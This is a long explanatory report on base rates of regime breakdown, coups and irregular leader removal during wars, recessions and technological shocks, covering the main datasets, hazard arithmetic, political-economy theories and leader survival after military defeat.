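# Regime instability during wars, economic crises and rapid technological shocks

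## What is being measured, and how a conditional base rate is calculated

Regime instability means events in which a country's leaders, or its rules for choosing them, change outside the ordinary course of politics. For example, soldiers depose a president, a crowd drives out a monarch, an invading army installs a new government, or an elected leader shuts parliament and rules by decree. Political scientists have tried for more than sixty years to explain when such events happen, and wars and economic crises are among the triggers they have studied most. If transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives quickly, it will be a shock of a kind nobody has observed, so any estimate of its political risk has to start from how governments fared in earlier shocks.

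### Six terms for different events

A regime is the set of formal and informal rules by which a country picks its leaders and keeps them in office. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, give the informal rules precedence where the two conflict. If the constitution prescribes elections but a circle of officers decides who governs, the officers' arrangement is the regime. Regime breakdown is a substantial change in these rules, so an ordinary election defeat never counts. Iran's regime broke down in 1979, when clerics replaced the shah's monarchy with an Islamic republic. Deciding whether a change is substantial requires judgment. Extending the vote from men to all adults qualifies in a country that holds real elections, but lowering the voting age from 20 to 18 does not.

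The term "irregular removal" applies to leaders, not regimes. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) uses it for any loss of office that breaks explicit rules or established conventions, usually through force or the threat of it. This includes assassinations, such as that of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981.

A coup is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to unseat the chief executive, as when officers took power in Niger in 2023. In a self-coup, the sitting leader illegally seizes extra power. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Brewer 2026) lists Tunisia in 2021 as a successful self-coup and Peru in 2022 as a failed one. In executive aggrandizement, which is slower, a sitting leader weakens the checks on the office step by step, often by legal means. A near example is Belarus, where Alexander Lukashenko consolidated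 personal rule through constitutional amendments in 1996. *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021) classes this case among changes led by the incumbent.

These events share a label but often happen separately. After Sadat's death, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. About 5% of monarchs lost office each year, but only about 2% of monarchies ended. In military dictatorships, 16% to 20% of leaders and about 13% of regimes fell each year. A researcher who measures regime survival by leader survival will therefore make autocracies look about half as durable as they are. The size of this error varies by type of autocracy, so it also distorts comparisons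 between types.

*Democracy and Development*, by Adam Przeworski and his coauthors, makes the opposite mistake. It concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships, but its data recorded unbroken stretches of autocracy, so the replacement of one dictatorship by another did not count as a failure. Geddes and colleagues point out that the result shows only that crises did not make democratization more likely. In the Geddes data, more than half of all autocratic breakdowns led to a new autocracy, and Przeworski's measure missed all of these.

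Causes also differ between types of event. Djuve and colleagues found that poverty is strongly associated with breakdown through popular uprising but not clearly with breakdown through coups. A study confined to coups also leaves out most regime transitions since the mid-1990s. Changes that incumbents led or guided, towards democracy or away from it, have consistently made up over half of all transitions in that period, by Djuve's count.

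### The main datasets

Most of the research draws on a handful of datasets, and each rests on its own rule for what to include.

Archigos lists the people who actually held power in each independent state and how each gained and lost it. Goemans and colleagues distinguish removal by a foreign state from irregular removal by domestic opponents, which is important in studies of war. If a foreign power only sponsors a domestic coup, they count it as an ordinary irregular removal.

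The Historical Regimes Data, built by Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, contains start and end dates for about 2,000 regimes, to the day where possible, and sorts their endings into 14 types. Gradual change is hard to date. In Italy, for example, the king lawfully appointed Benito Mussolini prime minister in October 1922, after years of Fascist violence, and Mussolini governed at first under the existing constitution. A year later, a new electoral law guaranteed a majority of seats to whichever party came first, even with only a quarter of the vote. The coders treated the year in between as a separate, short regime.

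The usual source for coups is Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate entries and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They removed 171 entries for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 that involved no open attempt to seize power, and 153 that were insurgent fighting. They also removed 52 in which the leader was the one seizing power, so the list excludes self-coups. A coup counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet attempt of 1991, in which Mikhail Gorbachev lost control for three days, is classed as a failure. The final list has 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

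Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a project based at the University of Gothenburg in which some 3,000 country experts help score political institutions year by year. Its scores rise and fall by degrees rather than marking events, which suits the study of executive aggrandizement and of autocratization, a gradual or sudden decline in a country's democratic qualities. To calculate a yearly risk from these scores, a researcher must first choose how large a drop to count.

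The 1953 overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq shows how much the coding rules differ. Powell and Thyne count it as a coup despite the American role, because Iranians carried it out. Archigos codes it as an irregular removal, and the Historical Regimes Data codes it as the end of a regime. Geddes and colleagues record no breakdown that year, and their data have a single Iranian monarchy lasting from 1925 to 1979.

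The current count of coups also depends on definitions. Brewer, writing in July 2026 and citing Powell and Thyne, gives more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized, 408 attempted and 281 that never got beyond conspiracy. Powell and Thyne leave out plots because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. Part of the Cline total's recent growth comes from older events. Of the 94 events the Cline Center added in January 2025, 66 came from a review of cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded. In late August 2026, when Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger to their own list, they announced that substantial revisions would follow within weeks.

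| Dataset | What it contains | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archigos | Leaders, and how each entered and left office | 1875–2004 in the version of 2009 | 188 countries |
| Historical Regimes Data | Regimes, and how each ended | 1789–2016 | About 2,000 regimes, 197 polities |
| Geddes and colleagues | Autocratic regimes | 1946–2010 | 280 regimes |
| Powell and Thyne | Coup attempts, failed and successful | 1950–2026 | More than 490 attempts |
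| Cline Center | Coups, failed attempts and conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 events |
| V-Dem | Yearly scores for democratic institutions | From 1789 | Nearly 200 polities |

### Hazard, relative risk and absolute risk

A hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not already happened. A conditional base rate is how often the event has happened in past cases that met a stated condition. Both come from counting cases, usually country-years (one country observed for one year).

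In an invented example, a dataset holds 10,000 country-years, 1,000 of them in wartime. Regimes break down in 60 of the wartime years and in 180 of the 9,000 peacetime years. The yearly hazard is then 60/1,000, or 6%, in war and 180/9,000, or 2%, in peace. The relative risk, the hazard under one condition divided by the hazard under another, is 3, and the absolute difference is 4 percentage points. The unconditional rate, 240/10,000 or 2.4%, is close to the peacetime rate because most of the country-years are peaceful.

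The risk of breakdown over several years follows from the probability of surviving each year. A regime with yearly hazard h survives one year with probability 1−h and n years with probability (1−h)^n, so its risk of breaking down within n years is 1−(1−h)^n. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary countries and a shock that triples the hazard.

| Normal yearly hazard | Ten-year risk, no shock | Hazard tripled for two years | Hazard tripled for all ten |
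|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 52.1% | 80.3% |

The relative risk is 3 in both rows. In the first country, the regime still has a 97% chance of surviving a decade of shock. In the second, the same multiplier changes survival from likely to unlikely. Because a large relative risk can go with a negligible absolute one, a finding that some shock "triples the risk of a coup" is of little use without the baseline rate. The length of the shock also matters. Two bad years add 12 percentage points to the second country's ten-year risk, and ten bad years add 40.

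Published studies often report an odds ratio where a reader might expect a relative risk. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For rare events, the two ratios are similar. An odds ratio of 3 raises a 5% hazard to 13.6%, close to the 15% that a relative risk of 3 would give. The difference is much larger at a hazard of 30%, where tripling the odds gives about 56% and tripling the risk gives 90%.

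The formula assumes that the hazard is constant over time and the same for every country studied. Neither assumption holds. Regimes tend to be more fragile when they are young, and mixing safe and unsafe countries makes the formula overstate the risk over several years. If half of a group has a yearly hazard of 0.1% and the other half 9.9%, the average is 5%, which is far from the hazard of either half. The formula then gives a 40% chance of breakdown within ten years, but the true figure for this group is about 33%.

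Narrowing the condition makes the cases more alike but shrinks the sample. If 2 of 20 cases ended in breakdown, the base rate is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

### How often regimes break down

Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of existing regimes broke down each year, according to Djuve and colleagues. About 20% broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and the rate came close to that in the years just after each world war. Applying the formula to the calm period's rates alone gives a ten-year risk of anywhere from 10% to 40%. A statistical search for breaks in the series found two long periods of frequent breakdown, 1798 to 1881 and 1913 to 1995, each followed by a quieter one. Breakdowns cluster in time, possibly because events in one country change behaviour in another, so a rate averaged over two centuries describes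 few individual decades well.

The way regimes break down varies as much as how often they do. Coups and foreign interventions together account for roughly half of all breakdowns since the French Revolution, and popular revolts for only 5%, according to Djuve, Knutsen and Wig's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* (2020).

The 457 coup attempts in 61 years average about 7.5 a year worldwide. Assuming an average of 140 independent states over the period, that is a little over 5 attempts, and between 2 and 3 successes, per 100 country-years. The total had reached "more than 490" by mid-2026. If the earlier entries have not changed much, that implies only about two attempts a year since 2010, or a rate nearer 1 per 100 country-years. Geography matters at least as much as date. Africa had 169 of the 457 attempts, and Europe had 12.

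The base rate also depends on the coder's threshold for recording a new regime. For the same country-years, Geddes and colleagues count 487 spells of autocracy or democracy, while the Historical Regimes Data contains 925 regimes. This difference in coding alone nearly doubles the apparent frequency of breakdown. Relative effects seem to depend less on the coding. When Djuve and colleagues ran the same statistical model on both datasets, slow growth, low income and partly democratic institutions predicted breakdown in each, and the estimate for growth barely changed. Applying a multiplier from one dataset to a base rate from another is therefore safer than carrying over the absolute figures, but only if the multiplier and the base rate concern the same kind of event.

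### Prediction and cause

A conditional base rate can show that a shock predicts instability, but not that it causes it. For example, a government that has lost control of the army may also have lost control of tax collection. If it defaults on its debts and then falls to a coup, the default was a good warning sign, but a loan that prevented the default might not have prevented the coup. This is one form of selection, the distortion that arises when the countries exposed to a shock already differed from the rest. Causation can also run backwards, as when investors who expect a coup withdraw their money and cause a recession before the coup happens. Djuve and colleagues measure breakdown a year after the economic conditions they use to predict it, which ensures that the conditions came first but does not rule out that people acted in anticipation of the breakdown.

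Prediction alone can be enough to judge how a government in default will fare if its country is much like past defaulters. Extending the record to a new kind of shock also requires an estimate of what shocks cause, because the past association may reflect which countries tended to get into trouble rather than the effects of that trouble.

Researchers have two main ways of isolating the effect. In a natural experiment, chance or nature determines who receives a shock, rather than the people under study. An instrument is an outside factor, such as rainfall, that changes the suspected cause and that the outcome could not have influenced. It helps only if it affects politics through the suspected cause alone. If rain cuts farm incomes but also keeps protesters at home, researchers cannot use it to isolate the effect of income.

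Some variables are associated only because the same events are counted in both, not because one causes or predicts the other. Powell and Thyne judged 38 events in a widely used dataset of armed conflicts to be coups. If researchers take wars from that dataset and coups from Powell and Thyne's, they will find an association between war and coups that is partly due to this overlap.

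## Theories of why a shock brings a government down or strengthens it

In most theories, a crisis can make a government easier to overthrow. The theories differ on whether a long crisis is as dangerous to the government as a brief one, and on how much hardship alone can do to start a revolt.

### The plotter's calculation

An officer considering a coup weighs the value of holding office, V, against the punishment for failure, C, which may be prison, exile or death. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when pV is greater than (1−p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(V+C).

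Suppose holding office is worth 10 units a year and a new ruler expects to keep it for ten years, so V is 100. If C is 50, the officer needs a chance of success above 50/150, or 33%. In normal times the chance is 30%, so the officer does not attempt a coup.

A recession then cuts the state's income by 30% and raises the chance of success to 40%. If the loss lasts one year, V falls only to 97. The expected gain is 0.4 × 97, or 38.8, the expected punishment is 0.6 × 50, or 30, and the officer attempts the coup. If the loss is permanent, V falls to 70, the expected gain is only 28, and the officer does not attempt it. With a permanent loss of 20%, the expected gain would be 32, enough to justify the attempt. The effect of a permanent shock therefore depends on whether the prize shrinks faster than the chance of success grows. In this example, the expected gain equals the expected punishment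 at a permanent loss of 25%.

The political scientist Nam Kyu Kim uses this distinction between transitory and lasting shocks to help explain why studies disagree about whether slow growth leads to coups. Earlier work had lumped the two together, but Kim separates them, using weather for transitory shocks and oil prices for lasting ones. This explanation depends on plotters being able to tell which kind of shock they face, which is often impossible in the first year of a crisis.

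A recession can raise a coup's chance of success for several reasons. Kim points to street protests, which show officers that others are also dissatisfied and help them coordinate. In the model of *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, nobody can observe an autocrat's policies directly, so people judge them by the economy's recent performance. Recessions make coups more likely in this model, but a higher level of income has no clear effect on their likelihood.

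Research on civil war also distinguishes between the level of income and changes in it. In *Economic shocks and civil war*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) show that wars follow falls in income because people then give up less income by fighting. Many writers have used the same reasoning to explain why poor countries have more wars, but the paper shows that it does not explain this, because people in a permanently poor country also have less to win.

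### Promises that nobody believes

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) applies a similar logic to conflict between classes. A rich elite governs, and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt destroys part of that year's income, which is a smaller loss in a recession. Most of the gain from a revolt comes in later years, so a recession barely changes it. A recession therefore makes revolt worthwhile for a short time.

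The elite can respond by taxing itself and paying the poor. But once the economy recovers, the poor again have more to lose by revolting, and the elite has no reason to keep paying. The poor foresee this, so a promise of future payments does not satisfy them.

In an invented example, a revolution would bring the poor 60 units more than the status quo over 20 years, and the elite can transfer at most 10 in any year. If the elite makes transfers only in recessions, which come one year in five, the poor can expect 10 now and an average of 38 over the other 19 years, a total of 48, which is too little to prevent a revolt. If the elite extends the vote instead, the poor majority sets taxes every year and can collect up to 200 over the 20 years, provided that democracy lasts. The elite gives up control of the institutions because the poor would not believe its promise of larger transfers in the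 future.

If recessions came one year in three, payments during recessions alone would total about 73, and the elite could stay in power. In this model, more frequent recessions therefore reduce the pressure to democratize, while deeper ones increase it. A permanent rise in the citizens' power could likewise produce lasting payments without a change of regime, because the citizens' threat to the elite would never lapse.

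The same problem arises in a democracy, with the roles of rich and poor reversed. During a recession the rich may have little to lose from a coup, and the poor cannot bind themselves to keep taxes low once the recession ends. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, fairly equal societies remain democratic. In more unequal ones, the poor have to cut taxes during recessions to avoid a coup. In the most unequal, even a zero tax rate does not prevent one, and the country alternates between regimes. Their example is Argentina, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1912, had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and returned to democracy after each one.

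In the model, average income by itself does not affect a regime's stability, because higher income raises the gains and costs of revolt in proportion. Rich countries are safer only if they differ in some other way, such as having milder recessions. Democracies that depend on natural resources are harder to consolidate. Taxing resources does little economic damage, so voters choose higher taxes, which gives the elite more reason to rebel.

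The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) made this commitment problem central to its account of the work that won Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics prize. But the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the poor act as a single player and that any revolution succeeds once enough of them take part. It also allows only changes between elite rule and democracy, so it does not cover the many cases in which one autocracy replaces another.

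Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, uses a simpler version of the model in which a revolt would ruin citizens unless they manage to organize, which happens with probability q. Anything that briefly helps them to organize would therefore give them the same temporary chance to revolt as a recession does.

Dorsch, Dunz and Maarek (2012), in *Macro Shocks, Regulatory Quality and Costly Political Action*, offer a rival explanation in which what citizens would lose by revolting stays the same. Citizens cannot see whether the ruler is enriching friends through hidden regulations, so they judge the ruler by the economy. Suppose they think an honest and a corrupt ruler equally likely, and a severe slump happens in 5% of years under an honest ruler and 20% under a corrupt one. After a slump, the probability that the ruler is corrupt rises from 50% to 80%. On this account, slumps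 should cause protest mainly where regulation is bad. In data on autocracies from 1960 to 2007, Dorsch and colleagues found a statistically significant effect only in the badly regulated countries. Because those countries also differ from the others in many other ways, this result does not rule out the explanation that slumps change what citizens would lose by revolting.

### How one changed mind can start a revolution

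These models treat the citizens as one player, whereas *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) starts with individuals. Each has almost no influence on the outcome and so considers only the personal consequences of taking a side. Openly siding with a weak opposition brings punishment and isolation, while praising a government one dislikes damages self-respect. Kuran calls hiding one's real view of the government preference falsification. Joining the opposition becomes safer as it grows, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which he or she switches sides.

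*COU 4*, a University of Rochester teaching page, presents a simplified version with a ten-person exercise. In the example below, each person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Final number protesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet society | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
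| B changes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Angrier society | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At first A protests alone, because B and C will each join only if two others are protesting. Then the police arrest B's brother, and B now needs only one. B joins A, then C joins them, then D, and eventually all ten are in the street, though nine of them hold the same views as before. In the third row most people are closer to revolt than in the first, and the average threshold is 1.8 instead of 4.6, but A still protests alone.

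Outsiders see only behaviour, so they cannot tell the first society from the third. Kuran recalls that a CIA study in September 1977 found the shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before the monarchy fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) gives the same explanation for why the East European revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise.

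In Kuran's account, a recession or a new method of production can turn people privately against the government without starting a revolution, because even the most hostile citizen may wait for someone else to protest first. B's change of mind was enough in the example because A was already protesting. A revolution can also start when people come to expect a larger opposition. In the angrier society, a false report of two protesters would bring everyone out to protest. The government may also lose its power to reward and punish, for instance after defeat in war, and this lowers many people's thresholds at once.

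This would explain why hardship predicts revolution so poorly. Bueno de Mesquita (2017) notes that the conditions scholars blame for revolutions are far more common than revolutions. But nobody can measure thresholds beforehand, so a historian can account for any revolution or quiet decade afterward by claiming that the potential for revolution did or did not exist.

The importance of a single person also depends on how strictly people follow their thresholds. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom end up joining. If the person with threshold 1 instead has threshold 2, only one person acts. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds randomness to this model. Each person joins with probability 1/(1+e^(m(T−L))), where T is the threshold, L is current participation (both in percent), and m sets how strictly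 people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, a person with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of joining a lone protester in any round, so the missing threshold seldom stops the crowd from growing for long. Macy and Evtushenko found that small amounts of randomness made outcomes more predictable, especially in large groups. Randomness could also start a cascade when nobody was willing to go first. One changed preference therefore probably matters less in a country of millions than in a group of ten.

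### How a shock can strengthen a leader

A shock also changes what the government can do. In lecture slides, the economist Bazzi explains how a rise in export prices can make conflict either less or more likely. Higher wages make fighting less attractive, and higher revenue pays for suppressing opponents, but the same revenue makes control of the state more valuable. In the coup example, a windfall that raises the value of office from 100 to 150 lowers the chance of success that plotters need from 33% to 25%, so plotters with a 30% chance would now act. If the government spends enough of the money on soldiers to cut their chance to 20%, they would not. In a recession, office is worth less but the government also has less to spend on soldiers, and unpaid soldiers may be the more urgent danger.

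*Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found that export price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of conflict, even when the shocks were large and the country was at high risk. Rising prices were weakly associated with shorter and less deadly wars. These results are evidence against the idea that a richer state attracts rebels. They are weaker evidence about coups, because officers already work inside the state and can seize its revenue without first raising an army.

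Rallying, in which the public unites behind its leader, is most plausible when people blame a foreign enemy or a natural disaster. In the threshold model, it raises the number of people who must already be protesting before others join. If C's threshold rose from 2 to 3 after B had changed sides, the revolt would stop at two people. Rallying protects the leader only while the public blames someone or something else, so a war that increases support at first may discredit the leader if it is lost.

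Leaders can also use the disorder to take more power. *The Logic of Political Violence*, by Besley and Persson, models a government and an opposition that can both choose force. In the model, economic shocks lead to violence only where institutions do little to share power. A leader who expects to lose office has less to fear from a failed self-coup, and a frightened public may resist less. Tunisia's president, for example, suspended parliament in July 2021 during a severe wave of covid-19. New technology could also help leaders take power by making repression easier. Slantchev and Matush (2019) find that even a moderate change in a ruler's capacity to repress can cause policy to change abruptly.

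The table applies each theory to four shocks. "Up" and "down" mean that the hazard of the event in the first column rises or falls. Most entries for lost wars and new technology extend the theories beyond the cases they were designed for.

| Theory and event | Recession | Lost war | Windfall | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotter's calculation: coup | Up if brief, unclear if lasting | Up, unless defeat also ruins the state's finances | Unclear: richer prize, better-paid army | Depends on whether it helps plotters or the ruler more |
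| Acemoglu and Robinson: democratization, or a coup against democracy | Up, especially if deep and in an unequal country | Up if it briefly makes revolt or a coup cheap | Down if brief; coups up in democracies that come to depend on resources | Up if it increases inequality or briefly helps people organize |
| Dorsch and colleagues: mass protest | Up under bad regulation, little change elsewhere | Up if defeat exposes a bad ruler | Down, because good times hide bad policy | Up if incomes fall short of what people expected |
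| Kuran: revolution | Small average effect, with rare sudden revolts | Up, because the government can punish less | Down if the money buys loyalty | Up if it reveals hidden opposition, down if it exposes dissenters |
| Ability to pay soldiers: coup or revolt | Up | Up | Down | Down if the state controls it, up if opponents do |
| Rallying: any removal of the leader | Little change, unless people blame foreigners | Down during the fighting, up after defeat | Little change | Little change, unless people see a foreign threat |
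| Leader's own opportunity: self-coup | Up where checks are weak | Unclear: more reason to act, fewer loyal troops | Up if the money pays for repression | Up if it makes repression cheaper |

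## Survival records of leaders and regimes in war

According to the theories, leaders are safer while the public rallies behind them during a war and more at risk after losing it. Records of how leaders left office broadly support this. They also show that the danger after a defeat is short-lived and comes mainly from coups, revolts and invaders rather than from voters.

### Two ways of losing office

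In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans follow the world's leaders from 1919 to 2003. They treat regular exits (election defeats, term limits, retirements) and irregular removals as competing risks, meaning that a leader faces both at once and whichever comes first ends the record. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) describes an earlier version of the data, which has 10,938 yearly records covering 2,130 leaders of 164 countries. Of these leaders, 1,319 left office regularly, 477 irregularly and 177 through death or ill health.

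The method amounts to two survival studies of the same leaders. In the study of irregular removal, a president who loses an election after four years counts as four years in which an irregular removal could have happened and did not. In the study of regular exits, that election is the event. Each study estimates the hazard as

h(t) = h₀(t) × α × e^(bx)

where h₀(t) is the risk facing any leader who has held office for time t, α is a factor for the leader's country, and x is a circumstance such as a lost war. The country factor is there because some countries lose leaders more often than their measured characteristics would predict. A circumstance with coefficient b multiplies the hazard by e^b, so a coefficient of 0.7 doubles it and a coefficient of 2.1 makes it about eight times as high.

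Those two multipliers are close to what Goemans found for a lost war. When all types of exit were pooled, defeat doubled the hazard of losing office. When they were separated, defeat raised the hazard of irregular removal about eightfold and had no clear effect on regular exits. One sentence in Goemans's draft mistakenly states that defeat lowers the hazard of irregular removal. The coefficient is positive in the draft's own results and in the later book, and the University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, a summary of the project, also reports that defeat makes exile, jail or death more likely.

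Separating the exits in this way is valid only if the risk of one kind does not affect the risk of the other. A leader who resigns to forestall a coup violates this assumption, because the data record a regular exit but not the threat that prompted it. Chiozza and Goemans tested the assumption in two ways. Neither test rejected it for leaders as a whole, but one rejected it every time for leaders of rich countries.

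### After a defeat

By Goemans's count, 8% of leaders who left office by regular means suffered exile, jail or death within a year, compared with 80% of those who left by irregular means. Such punishment is therefore a fair but imperfect sign of irregular removal. The table gives Chiozza and Goemans's counts for the first year after a conflict. A crisis is an international confrontation that stopped short of war. The last column divides the share punished by 4.3%, the approximate share punished in leader-years without conflict.

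| Outcome | Leaders | Still in office | Exiled, jailed or killed | Share punished | Relative to no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, defeat | 49 | 25 | 19 | 39% | 9.0 |
| War, victory | 45 | 40 | 3 | 7% | 1.6 |
| War, draw | 55 | 49 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Crisis, defeat | 127 | 103 | 13 | 10% | 2.4 |
| Crisis, victory | 152 | 133 | 4 | 3% | 0.6 |
| Crisis, draw | 189 | 168 | 4 | 2% | 0.5 |
| All wars | 149 | 114 | 22 | 15% | 3.4 |
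| All crises | 468 | 404 | 21 | 4% | 1.0 |

Half of the leaders who lost a war were still in office a year later. Of the 19 who were punished, 12 went into exile, 7 went to jail, and none died within the year. The 39% share punished is uncertain because there are so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 54%.

Averaged over all outcomes, the rate of punishment after a war was about three and a half times the normal rate, and defeats account for all of the excess. The average rate after crises was no different from the peacetime rate. A forecast made before a war's outcome is known should therefore start from the average for all wars, not the higher rate for defeats. This assumes that future wars will end in defeat about as often as these did.

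The danger after a defeat also passed quickly. Of the 25 defeated leaders observed in the second year, one was punished. That is 4%, the ordinary rate, although with only 25 leaders the true rate could easily be several times higher. A draw gave less protection than the zero in the table suggests. Four of 49 leaders were punished in the second year after a drawn war, and the rate over the first four years was 4.1% per leader-year, also about normal.

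If states with weak governments and restless armies lose more wars, part of the ninefold ratio is due to those weaknesses rather than to defeat. Leaders also choose which wars to start, so the losers are not a random sample of leaders. The ratio is based on punishment rather than removal from office, so it doesn't count the three defeated leaders who left office and stayed safe. A leader overthrown before the war had an outcome may not be among the 49.

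Statistical adjustment deals with some of these problems. In the book's summary model, which includes the role and outcome of each conflict and the country factor, defeat in war multiplies the hazard of irregular removal by about 18 (95% interval 10 to 35). The draft's figure of 8 (interval 4 to 16) comes from a model that also adjusts for regime type, income, growth, trade, the leader's age and how the leader came to power. Differences between countries and leaders therefore probably explain much of the larger figure, though the two models also differ in other ways.

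Chiozza and Goemans estimate that defeat multiplied a leader's hazard of irregular removal by about 16 whether output was growing or shrinking, so there is no sign that a recession makes defeat proportionally more dangerous. Their estimate for rich countries is about 37, but it rests on so few removals that the interval runs from less than 2 to more than 800. In those countries defeat also raised the hazard of a regular exit about twelvefold. In other countries, angry officers may remove a defeated leader before voters can.

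### Attackers, targets and types of regime

About 3% of leaders who started a conflict were punished in a given year, compared with about 6% of leaders whom another state attacked. Goemans argues that attackers can pick the time and place and send potential plotters to the front. In 1978 Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, faced a revolt by army units loyal to a purged deputy. The surviving rebels fled into Tanzania, and Amin's troops invaded after them. When Tanzanian forces recaptured the invaded area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers, apparently mutineers whom Amin's side had executed. But Tanzania won the war, and its army drove Amin from power in 1979.

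The low rate among attackers may arise partly because leaders tend to start conflicts when they are secure in office, as the Rochester summary reports. In the 2008 estimates, leaders who start a conflict face about 0.35 times the peacetime hazard of irregular removal. Defeat multiplies the hazard by 8.1 compared with a leader who played the same part in a conflict but has no outcome counted against them. A leader who starts a war and loses it within the year therefore faces about 2.8 times the peacetime hazard (0.35 × 8.1).

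The next table converts this into absolute risks, using Goemans's estimates for leaders who themselves took power irregularly. Mixed regimes are partly democratic ones.

| Type of regime | One-year risk of irregular removal, at peace | One-year risk, started and lost a war | Five-year risk, at peace | Five-year risk, started and lost a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 3.3% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
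| Presidential democracy | 5.6% | 15.3% | 13.5% | 29.5% |
| Autocracy | 8.9% | 23.5% | 20.9% | 43.1% |
| Mixed regime | 14.8% | 37.1% | 33.2% | 62.2% |
| Regime in transition | 16.3% | 40.2% | 36.1% | 66.1% |

The same relative risk adds 6 percentage points to the one-year risk in a parliamentary democracy and 22 in a mixed regime. The five-year figures assume that nothing else ends the leader's term first, so they are too high for democracies, where most leaders lose an election or retire within five years.

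How a leader came to power matters about as much as losing a war the leader started. In a mixed regime at peace, the one-year risk is 4.5% for a leader who took office by the rules and 14.8% for one who did not. This difference shrinks with time in office and disappears by about the fifth year.

### Invaders and domestic opponents

Either the enemy or domestic opponents may remove a leader after a lost war. An occupying army will usually want to get rid of anyone who could organize resistance. At home, Goemans argues, defeat gives officers a motive for a coup, which can save their careers when the army is reorganized or the peace terms limit its size and weapons, as often happens. Defeat also persuades people that the leader is incompetent and that others think so too, which makes it easier to act together. Bolivia lost two presidents in this way after its defeat by Paraguay in the Chaco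 War of the 1930s.

Foreign forces carried out 43 of the roughly 478 irregular removals between 1919 and 2003, or about one for every 250 leader-years. Goemans could not estimate how much of the danger to leaders after a defeat came from foreign forces, because a test showed that the risks of removal by foreign and domestic forces were not independent. The multipliers of 8 and 18 therefore combine both risks. They are probably too high for a shock that discredits a government but brings no invader.

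Invasion is only part of the explanation. Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992), in *War and the Fate of Regimes*, studied every participant in an international war from 1816 to 1975 and counted only violent regime changes that began at home. These changes were associated with the war's outcome, whether the state had started the war or been its target, and how heavy the war's losses were. The association with losses is relevant to other kinds of shock because it suggests that governments suffer politically for a war's losses as well as for its result.

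This study also extends the evidence to regimes, whereas Chiozza and Goemans's data cover only leaders. Djuve and colleagues found a surge in regime breakdowns just after each world war, which is consistent with an effect of defeat on regimes. But those years also brought collapsing empires, occupation and revolutions that spread across borders, so the whole rise should not be attributed to defeat.

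### Coups during international and civil wars

A war can protect a leader from a coup until the war is lost. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states. They argue that a long war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. An officer at the front, for example, cannot easily meet fellow plotters or move troops into the capital.

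This is compatible with the findings on defeat, because Talmadge and Piplani measure only how a continuing war affects coups, whereas Chiozza and Goemans measure what follows a war's outcome and include revolts, assassinations and invasions. Together, the two results describe a risk of forcible removal that stays low during a long war and jumps if the war ends in defeat. A study that averaged this risk over the war and its aftermath could easily find that war has no effect.

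Curtis Bell and Jun Koga Sudduth found in *The Causes and Outcomes of Coup during Civil War* (2017) that soldiers attempt coups more often during a civil war but succeed less often. The earlier example of an officer weighing a coup shows how these can both be true. That officer valued office at 100 and faced a punishment of 50 for failure, and so needed a 33% chance of success, assuming that staying loyal carried no loss. If rebels are advancing and loyalty now carries an expected loss of 20, a coup with a 25% chance of success is worth 0.25 × 100 minus 0.75 × 50, or −12.5, which is better than losing 20. The officer will now act on any chance above 20%, so coup attempts become more common and a larger share of them fail.

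In Mali, soldiers angry at the government's handling of a rebellion in the north overthrew the president in March 2012. Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022, and the officers behind both blamed the government for failing to contain jihadist insurgents.

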